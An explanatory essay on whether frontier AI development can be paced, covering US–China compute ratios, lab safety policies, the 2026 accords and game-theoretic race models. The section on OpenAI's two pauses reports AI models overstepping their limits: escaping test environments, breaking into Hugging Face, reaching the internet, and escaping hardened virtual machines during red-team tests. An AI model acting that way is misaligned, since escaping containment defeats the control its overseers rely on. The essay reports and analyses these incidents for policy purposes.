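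Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes the most detailed case that a country can slow down without losing. The article comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Parrack's version of pacing slows only frontier research, for instance by capping the computing power labs use for it, and lets labs keep putting AI to use.

The main claim is that America's research lead of a few months matters less than its lead in computing power, which Parrack puts at about nine to one. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten puts it at ten to one.

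A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, Parrack estimates that this makes research only about 1.9 times as fast when the two sides' models are equally good. On these figures, speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so the American lab could match its rival's pace with less than 30% of its own compute. If it used twice as much as the rival, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and have more than 40% left for safety, security and customers.

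Even if research speeds were equal, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17. This assumes that the United States does the matching research only once. If three American labs each had to match all of China's research separately, the ratio would still be 15.

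Parrack also doubts that racing is much faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A steadier pace might have prevented some of these problems. A slower pace would also give the labs time to improve their security, without which China could steal much of the lead overnight.

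One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. The 3.5-fold advantage is over a single Chinese lab, so pooling would reduce it. An American lab with a third of its country's compute would still have three times as much as all of China, but one with a ninth would only match China. Pooling would probably require an order from the Chinese government, and the US government could then bring American labs together.

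Another risk is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. That would be serious, because the argument depends on the nine-to-one ratio. But data centers take time to build and are hard to hide, so American labs should have some warning and could speed up again. The two scenarios for 2028 that Anthropic published in May also depend mainly on export controls. In one, the United States tightens the controls, keeps its advantage in compute and has its best chance of engaging China on safety. In the other, it leaves the loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up.

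The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. At 1.9 times China's speed, an American lab gains 0.9 months of progress on its rival every month, so it could make up a two-month deficit in a little over two months. This answer is the least reassuring, because the 1.9 figure holds only if both sides have equally good models, and a rival that had pulled ahead would have better AI researchers. Two months might also be too long to be behind during an intelligence explosion.

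The estimate is good evidence that the United States could slow down moderately without losing its lead, as long as the export controls hold and someone is watching China's progress closely. It is much weaker evidence that a single company could do the same, since Anthropic has no nine-to-one advantage over OpenAI or Google.

The time gained might also not be enough. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting research on stronger models to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

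### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work while its competitors carried on. In July, its models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

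On August 18 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, for the latest models it intended to release. By then it had a second reason for caution, because early evidence suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring, and said the work had brought "great cost and delays". Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on August 28, while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

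Rivals did not stop. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. But both companies had already held back some models without a formal agreement, and *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares the moment to a caution flag in motor racing. Siegler also lists less flattering explanations: the labs might want to keep out newcomers, cut spending before selling shares, or be short of computing power.

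The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It was also caused by a containment failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

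OpenAI then moved frontier training into an environment with no live internet connection and had its strongest models attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Training resumed with stronger defenses. A central system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

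No rival is known to have paused along with OpenAI in September, although the heads of several had endorsed pacing days earlier. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said then that the shift toward safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies. By late November, OpenAI was describing its pause as a competitive disadvantage and arguing that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

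OpenAI is still one of the three leading developers, so a frontier lab can evidently pause for several weeks and stay among the leaders. The pauses are weaker evidence about deliberate restraint. OpenAI stopped because its containment had failed, and it restarted as soon as it thought it had fixed the problem. A lab that stopped for six months because it didn't know how to make its next model safe would be taking a much larger risk.

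### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic once promised to take that risk in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training whenever its models' capabilities outgrew its safety measures. The exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A version from October 2024 widened the exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

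In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's reasoning that the world is less safe if one lab stops while its rivals race on. The company best known for unilateral caution had thus adopted the replacement objection. Under the policy that followed, if Anthropic has a lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone. It no longer promises to stop if its rivals are level with it and keep going.

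OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment.

These conditions make the promises more believable, since few people expected a company to destroy its business to keep a pledge. But they also weaken the promises, because if every lab may relax when a rival does, the least careful lab can lower the standard for all of them. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a lab has a lead, because the strongest systems are unreleased.

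Even a lab with a lead would find the promise hard to keep. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead and finds that its new model has dangerous goals and can't be reliably controlled. Under its policy, it should delay. If each day of delay took $2 billion off its valuation, two months would cost about $120 billion, and everyone at the company would be under pressure to conclude that the argument for safety was already strong enough.

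## The case for slowing down together, and what has been agreed

The main attraction of a joint slowdown is that the leading developers could all gain time for safety work while keeping roughly their current ranking. Supporters think most competitors would hold back if they were sure the others would, so the task is to provide that assurance.

The extra time also has to be useful. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to make AI safe would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

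### When rivals can cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe five conditions that make cooperation among AI companies more likely. They say a company cooperates if it keeps investing an acceptable amount in safety on the understanding that its rivals will do the same.

Suppose a company gets *a* if both it and its rival cooperate, *b* if it cooperates and the rival defects, *c* if it defects and the rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If it thinks the rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

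*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Each of the five conditions changes one of these quantities:

- High trust means a higher *p*.
- Shared upside means a higher *a*, so both gain a lot from cooperating.
- Low exposure means a higher *b*, so a company that cooperates alone loses little.
- Low advantage means a lower *c*, so a company gains little by cheating a cooperative rival.
- Shared downside means a lower *d*, so both suffer if both defect.

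In a stag hunt, the company should cooperate once *p* is greater than (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*). With the payoffs used earlier (4, 1, 3 and 2), this threshold is one half. If *b* rose from 1 to 1.5, the threshold would fall to one third, and if *c* also fell from 3 to 2, it would fall to one fifth. The company therefore needs less trust to cooperate when betrayal harms the victim less and benefits the cheater less. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone is never enough, so something such as a fine for cheating has to change the payoffs first.

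Trust and payoffs also affect each other. A company that shows it trusts a rival gives that rival a reason to trust it in return, and distrust spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues admit that their model leaves out the possibility that companies cooperate to different degrees, neglect safety without meaning to, or cannot tell whether a rival is keeping its word.

The American labs meet some of the conditions. They share a large downside, because a serious accident at one lab could bring public anger and strict regulation on all of them. They also share an upside, since slowing down together would give them all extra time to make their systems safer without falling behind one another.

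But Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leaders are close together, as the top three labs are. A lab that sped up while the others waited could quickly take some of their customers, so each lab could gain a lot by cheating and lose a lot if a rival cheated, even if OpenAI got through its pauses. The labs have some basis for trust because many senior researchers share the same worries, but no lab can see what its rivals are training.

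Outside pressure can improve these payoffs. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reasons are regulation, liability and pressure from customers.

The paper is about companies, but its test can also be applied to governments, though most of the conditions are harder for them to meet. China and the United States do share the downside, since a superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger both. How much a cheater would gain depends on whether a short lead can be decisive, which is disputed.

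China is more exposed than the United States if the other side breaks an agreement to slow down. The United States could probably recover from a brief betrayal because of its large advantage in computing power, while China starts out behind. Trust is the weakest of the conditions for cooperation, partly because of American chip controls.

### What the companies have promised

On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. They wrote that no one was doing this alone because every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down. An early version of the letter had 1,171 signatures, which later rose to 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, the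 chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

The letter binds nobody, because its signers made a request to a government and promised nothing about their own work. It may still have increased trust. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that people at each lab know their rivals are worried, and know that their rivals know the same about them. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

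Amodei published his call for pacing on September 12, and Day's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported it the same day. Altman and Musk responded favorably, according to Karpf, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter, though their support did not commit any of them to anything.

Anthropic committed to the first step of Amodei's plan by promising outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They can check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its training process and its finished models. The first evaluators had started work by the end of November. The promise binds only Anthropic, which could withdraw it.

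Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators at Anthropic have no such power. They could still give rivals some of the assurance they need, because a rival is more likely to believe METR than Anthropic's own statements.

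The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. President Trump signed it with six executives: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk. *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, hire an independent auditor to judge whether the controls work, and set up a board committee at each company to review the results.

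The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It contains no penalties, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk only its reputation. Trump said the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also planned to name a committee of about ten people to oversee the arrangement. The text leaves open the possibility that the steps will later become law.

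The Accord sets no limit on speed either. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump supported a rapid expansion of data centers on the same day. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Still, all three leading American labs signed the Accord, and each could get better information about the others from independent audits if the findings become public.

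In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei moves from voluntary promises to law. He proposes that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the labs. The law would also limit how fast AI systems can build their successors and let the government block risky training. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

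The most specific part is the speed limit, under which a lab with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The company is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. These measures apply only to Anthropic, which could drop them without breaking any law.

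A federal law would bind every frontier developer in the United States, but it may not come soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's call was poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Parekh expects this to shape the rules in 2027. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

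### What governments have promised

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have agreed on little that either could enforce. In September, around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit, the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help if, for example, an American lab's AI agents broke into Chinese computers and Beijing mistook the accident for an attack. It doesn't commit either country to developing AI more slowly, and if one of them hid an accident, the other could do little except complain.

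Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Without an agreed text, neither government can easily show that the other has broken its word.

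A broader group met in Paris on November 9 at the invitation of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The resulting Paris Call is the most detailed of these agreements. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. All the signers promise to share information about serious incidents.

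The list of signers changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies on November 9. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies on November 10. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had been added, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI was no longer included. Both lists included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.

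*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Neither the list of signatories nor the list of non-signatories includes xAI or any Chinese developer. The Paris Call therefore covers two of the three leading labs but not the two countries that matter most.

CeSIA, a French safety group that Stanciuc cites, complains that the Call is too weak. It sets no common limits on risk and no penalties. The signers promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize, but how binding that promise is depends on each country's laws. They commit to even less on incidents, agreeing only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

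### Objections to a joint slowdown

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies bending regulation to their own advantage. A company worth a trillion dollars can afford audits and resident evaluators far more easily than a newcomer can. A general slowdown would also suit whichever company is ahead, which Karpf thinks is Anthropic.

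The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. The waiting period would slow the leader most, because it applies to much stronger new models and gives rivals time to catch up. Rules that cover only the most capable systems would also spare most startups. A company can benefit from a rule that is good for the public, so Amodei's motives don't determine whether the law is a good idea.

Karpf is as suspicious of Amodei's interests as Sacks is, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself and the public needs regulators with real power. An example from Askell and colleagues supports this. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear program and punish violations.

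Under antitrust law, three companies that dominate a market may be acting as a cartel if they agree to develop their products more slowly, which is why Amodei wants government support for some forms of coordination. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

Askell and colleagues answer part of this objection. Antitrust law protects competition that benefits consumers, and a race to cut safety harms them. Companies can agree on minimum safety standards and still compete to develop better products. This defense is much weaker for an agreement on speed, which restricts development itself. A law that applied the same limit to every company would be legally safer, because the companies wouldn't need a private deal, and it would also bind a lab that refused to join one.

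Chinese critics have a stronger case than American supporters of pacing usually admit. Amodei promises in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers more time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", which gives some support to the charge of containment that Qi reported. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

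Supporters can correctly reply that China would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe even if it stayed behind. But a government may prefer that risk if it believes the leading country intends to use its lead against it. An American offer would be more convincing if it gave China something it would lose by cheating, such as access to some chips or to the benefits of American AI. Amodei would probably resist offering chips, because he regards the export controls as essential.

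Companies also remain under commercial pressure even if they sign agreements. Karpf notes that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's initial public offering despite his worries. Caution has not always hurt share prices, however. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the November announcement. They had briefly fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a wait of 90 days than to one of 14.

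There is also good reason to doubt that Trump and Xi will agree to slow down. Their governments gave different accounts of the same conversation, and Trump's administration opposes heavy regulation at home. Without a law limiting the speed of American labs, Trump could promise China a slowdown but would have to rely on the labs to carry it out. Xi has more control over Chinese companies, but American officials would want proof that he was using it.

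Smaller agreements need less trust. Even governments that deeply distrusted each other signed arms control treaties during the Cold War. If the incident channel works in a real emergency, each government will have some evidence that the other keeps its word, which is how Askell and colleagues expect trust to grow. But this kind of trust takes time to build, and AI may leave little time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello.

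### Agreeing on safety, agreeing on speed

In 2026, companies and governments mostly accepted safety measures such as audits, tests, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms. These are easier to agree on than a slowdown because a developer can adopt all of them and still try to build the next model first. A slowdown would require the leader to stop extending its lead and the followers to stop trying to catch up.

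Speed is also harder to define. An auditor can check whether a company tests its models before release. To check whether it is going too fast, the auditor would need an agreed measure of progress and access to the company's internal research.

Some safety rules do slow development, however. If a lab has to show that a model is safe before training continues, the time this takes depends on how hard the model is to control. Amodei's waiting period slows development more directly. Suppose a new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one. During a wait of *w* days, the lab does work that would have taken only *w*/*s* days with the new model, so the rule delays it by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model speeds up research by 20%, a 60-day wait delays the lab by 10 days. If it triples the speed, the same wait delays the lab by 40 days. The rule therefore has little effect on ordinary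 progress but a large one on an intelligence explosion, which it is meant to prevent.

Anthropic's 14-day wait would set it back about nine days even in the second case. The company proposes a law that would require a wait at least four times as long and would also bind its American rivals. The two waits may differ in length for other reasons, but the gap suggests how much more restraint a company might accept if it were sure its competitors had to do the same.

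## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Labs and governments often say they would slow down if their rivals did. That promise is believable in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Aschenbrenner's argument against a treaty nearly assumes a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma. No model can settle the question, because nobody can measure the payoffs, but comparing several models shows which payoffs the answer depends on.

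### A model with three quantities

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, offers the simplest model. It responds to Aschenbrenner and to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates. Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. A country that held back would therefore have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence could work for AI only if the chance of catastrophe were "well north of 50%".

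In the model, two players, A and B, each decide whether to build superintelligence. Winning the race with a system that stays under control is worth *W*. Losing to such a system is worth −*W*, because the model assumes that whatever the winner gains is taken from the loser. A catastrophe is worth *D*, a negative number, to each player. The letter *p*, which stood for trust in earlier sections, is here the chance that the winner loses control of its system and causes the catastrophe. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. Only the winner's system matters, because it will stop or defeat any that comes later.

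A's expected payoffs are as follows:

- If both hold back, nothing happens and A gets 0.
- If only A builds, it gets (1 − *p*)*W* − *p*|*D*|.
- If only B builds, A gets −(1 − *p*)*W* − *p*|*D*|.
- If both build and no catastrophe follows, A is as likely to gain *W* as to lose it, so these cancel out. A gets −*p*|*D*|.

If B builds, A's payoff is −(1 − *p*)*W* − *p*|*D*| if it does not build and −*p*|*D*| if it does, so A gains (1 − *p*)*W* by building. The catastrophe term is the same in both cases because B has already created the danger. Building is therefore always A's best reply to a rival that builds.

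Now suppose B holds back. A gets 0 if it also holds back, so building is better only if (1 − *p*)*W* > *p*|*D*|, which rearranges to

*p* < *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

Below this threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Building is the dominant strategy, but it leaves both players with −*p*|*D*| when both would prefer 0. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player's best move is to match its rival.

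If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Ash's 50% is correct only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. With *W* = 1 and |*D*| = 9, A's payoffs at two levels of risk are:

| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
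| Only B builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, A would gain 0.5 by breaking an agreement that B was keeping. At 20%, it would lose 1.

The post also draws the opposite conclusion from Ash's nuclear comparison. It treats building bombs as a prisoner's dilemma but launching them as a stag hunt, because each side would rather not launch if the other doesn't, but would rather strike first if the other is about to. If making a superintelligence is the same as firing it, launching bombs is the better comparison.

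### Why a stag hunt can still end in racing

Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Building gains A (1 − *p*)*W* whatever B does, since it turns either nothing into a win or a certain loss into an even chance. But it adds a danger worth *p*|*D*| only if B would have held back. A should therefore hold back when *qp*|*D*| is at least (1 − *p*)*W*, or

*q* ≥ (1 − *p*)*W* / (*p*|*D*|)

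For |*D*| = 9*W*, the required confidence falls quickly as the danger rises:

| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Confidence A needs in B's restraint |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

One of the post's conclusions is that an agreement with China is possible in principle by the lab leaders' own estimates, since Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. The top row weakens this conclusion. At exactly 10%, A would have to be certain that B would cooperate, and no treaty can provide that certainty. The conclusion is much safer for someone who thinks a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, because they would need only 9% confidence in B at the same level of risk.

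Small doubts about a rival can also grow into an arms race. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two states that almost certainly prefer that neither arms, although each would arm if it expected the other to. Suppose each state sees a 2% chance that its rival is the rare kind that always arms. A state that needs to be more than 98% sure its rival won't arm will then arm as well. If another 3% of possible rivals are that nervous, the chance of facing an armed rival rises to 5%, so states that need to be more than 95% sure arm too. Under some conditions, this continues until an arms race is certain.

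Baliga and Sjöström also find that talking can help. If the chance of facing a rival that always arms is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which the states exchange messages first and the probability of an arms race is close to zero. This is surprising because the messages aren't binding, and aggressive and peaceful states have equal reason to sound friendly, since both want the other side unarmed. Talking works because the states in between want to match their rival's choice. They care most about finding out what it will be, so they behave differently in the talks. This is a reason to take the employees' open letter and the US–China dialogue a little more seriously, even though neither has legal force.

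Players may also race out of habit. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares AI developers to two tenants of a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one tenant's candles will burn down both apartments. A tenant whose neighbor lights candles may as well enjoy some too, so there is an equilibrium in which both do. But not lighting candles seems the natural default. The best explanation Conitzer can find for the dangerous equilibrium is that the tenants used to light tiny, harmless candles, and when the shops began to sell only large ones, each still expected the other to keep lighting them.

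AI developers have pushed ahead for years with systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Each may now expect the others to keep going with systems that can design their own successors. In the LessWrong model, *q* then starts low, and continuing is rational for each developer even though all of them would prefer to stop.

### If someone is certain to build it

Both players in the LessWrong model can choose a future without superintelligence. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) remove that option in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND. They assume that one of two countries will build AGI, and that each country chooses only whether to keep a baseline pace or speed up by giving less priority to safety.

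Call the payoff for the country that gets there first *F*, and the payoff for the other *S*. At equal speeds, each country has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival speeds up has a smaller chance, *x*. If either speeds up, both pay a cost *c* for the danger this creates. Speeding up raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x* whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

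(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) > *c*

When *c* is larger than the left side, the race is a stag hunt, in which both countries can settle at the baseline pace or both can speed up. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and *x* is 30%. Speeding up then gains a country 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost *c* is 1 and in a stag hunt if it is 3. In the stag hunt, each country should keep to the baseline pace if it thinks the other is at least 53% likely (1.6/3) to do the same.

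A prisoner's dilemma is only one of the report's two main results, despite the title. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the risks and have some way to coordinate, but they do not say that most plausible values lead to a prisoner's dilemma.

Like the LessWrong test, theirs compares the private gain from racing with the shared danger that racing adds. But if AGI will be built regardless, only the extra danger from haste counts. A government that thinks careful development is nearly as dangerous as hurried development will see little reason to slow down, however much it fears AGI.

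In a repeated version of RAND's model, countries choose again and again until AGI arrives, and they earn something from their AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development earns more than racing during that period, especially if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Customer demand therefore makes restraint easier if customers want reliability, and harder if they want the newest model.

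*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) makes the stronger assumption that the race is already under way and that if one state doesn't deploy AGI, its rival will. Tan finds a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which a state deploys AGI even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had.

Suppose AGI is 80% likely to be safe. A catastrophe would lower each state's payoff by 20, and deploying lowers the deployer's payoff by 1. Safe AGI is worth 4 to the state that deploys it and nothing to the other. If either state deploys, both face an expected loss from catastrophe of 0.2 × 20 = 4. The state that deploys expects 0.8 × 4 − 4 − 1 = −1.8, and the state that waits expects −4. Each would rather deploy than let the other do so.

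Because a catastrophe would harm both states equally, it doesn't affect the comparison. A state with a rival will deploy once AGI is worth more than 1/0.8 = 1.25, whereas a state with no rival would wait until it was worth 5/0.8 = 6.25. The suicide region lies between these values. Doubling the harm from 20 to 40 would raise the upper limit to 11.25 and leave the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

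Confidence in one's own safety work adds to the incentive to deploy first. If a state thinks its system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first seems to reduce the expected harm from catastrophe by 0.1 × 20 = 2. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if AGI had no other value. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals.

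The arithmetic is right, but Tan compares only leading with following and leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys. This comparison is the LessWrong model with *q* set to zero, where building is always the better choice. Tan acknowledges the difference, noting that Abraham and colleagues describe the decision before a race begins. The suicide region shows how hard it is for one state to leave the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt by itself, but it doesn't rule out the states leaving together.

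Tan doubts that voluntary pauses can achieve this, because they don't change the payoffs. Tan proposes sharing the prize instead. In the example above, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives at least 44% of AGI's value. The proposal also makes sense in the LessWrong model, where a smaller *W* lowers both the threshold and the confidence each player needs. But like Aschenbrenner's offer to China, the deal would depend on the winner honoring it despite having the power to ignore it.

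According to a plain-language version of the argument published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, states race because they regard defeat as worse than a shared catastrophe. In Tan's model, states can race without such an extreme preference. In the example, the loser only misses the prize, and both states still deploy.

### If a player that pauses can still win

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. It models two states, a front-runner and a laggard, that each choose to race or pause. In the model, a state that wins while racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and a state that wins while pausing never does. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

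The key quantity is *C*, the cost of losing control, measured so that a safe win is worth 1. Let *L* be a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. In the version where the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure which of them is ahead, the formulas in the paper reduce to two conditions. A state should pause in reply to a pause if *C* is at least 5.18*L* − 1, and in reply to a race if *C* is at least 19.7*L* − 1. This gives the following thresholds for *C*:

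| | Evenly matched states | Front-runner (88% likely to win) | Laggard (12% likely to win) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the rival pauses | 1.6 | Any cost | 3.6 |
| Pauses even if the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

For evenly matched states, racing is the only equilibrium when *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state should pause regardless of what the other does.

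Trust matters less when one state is clearly ahead. Below 1.4, both states race. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner pauses while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it, which the paper calls "Subversion". Above 3.6, both pause, because the front-runner will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then does best by pausing too. Greater uncertainty about the race's outcome also favors restraint. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the thresholds for evenly matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

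Pausing can be the best reply to racing here because a state that pauses still has some chance of winning, and if it wins, its system is safe. Against an equally capable rival that races, the pausing state wins about 18% of the time, which cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. In the LessWrong model, by contrast, holding back against a rival that builds doesn't reduce the danger.

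This assumption favors restraint. A state that had truly stopped developing superintelligence could not be the first to build it, so the model's "moratorium" is closer to developing it slowly and very carefully, and nobody knows how to make even that perfectly safe. The model is better evidence that a front-runner has room to be cautious than that two states would both agree to stop.

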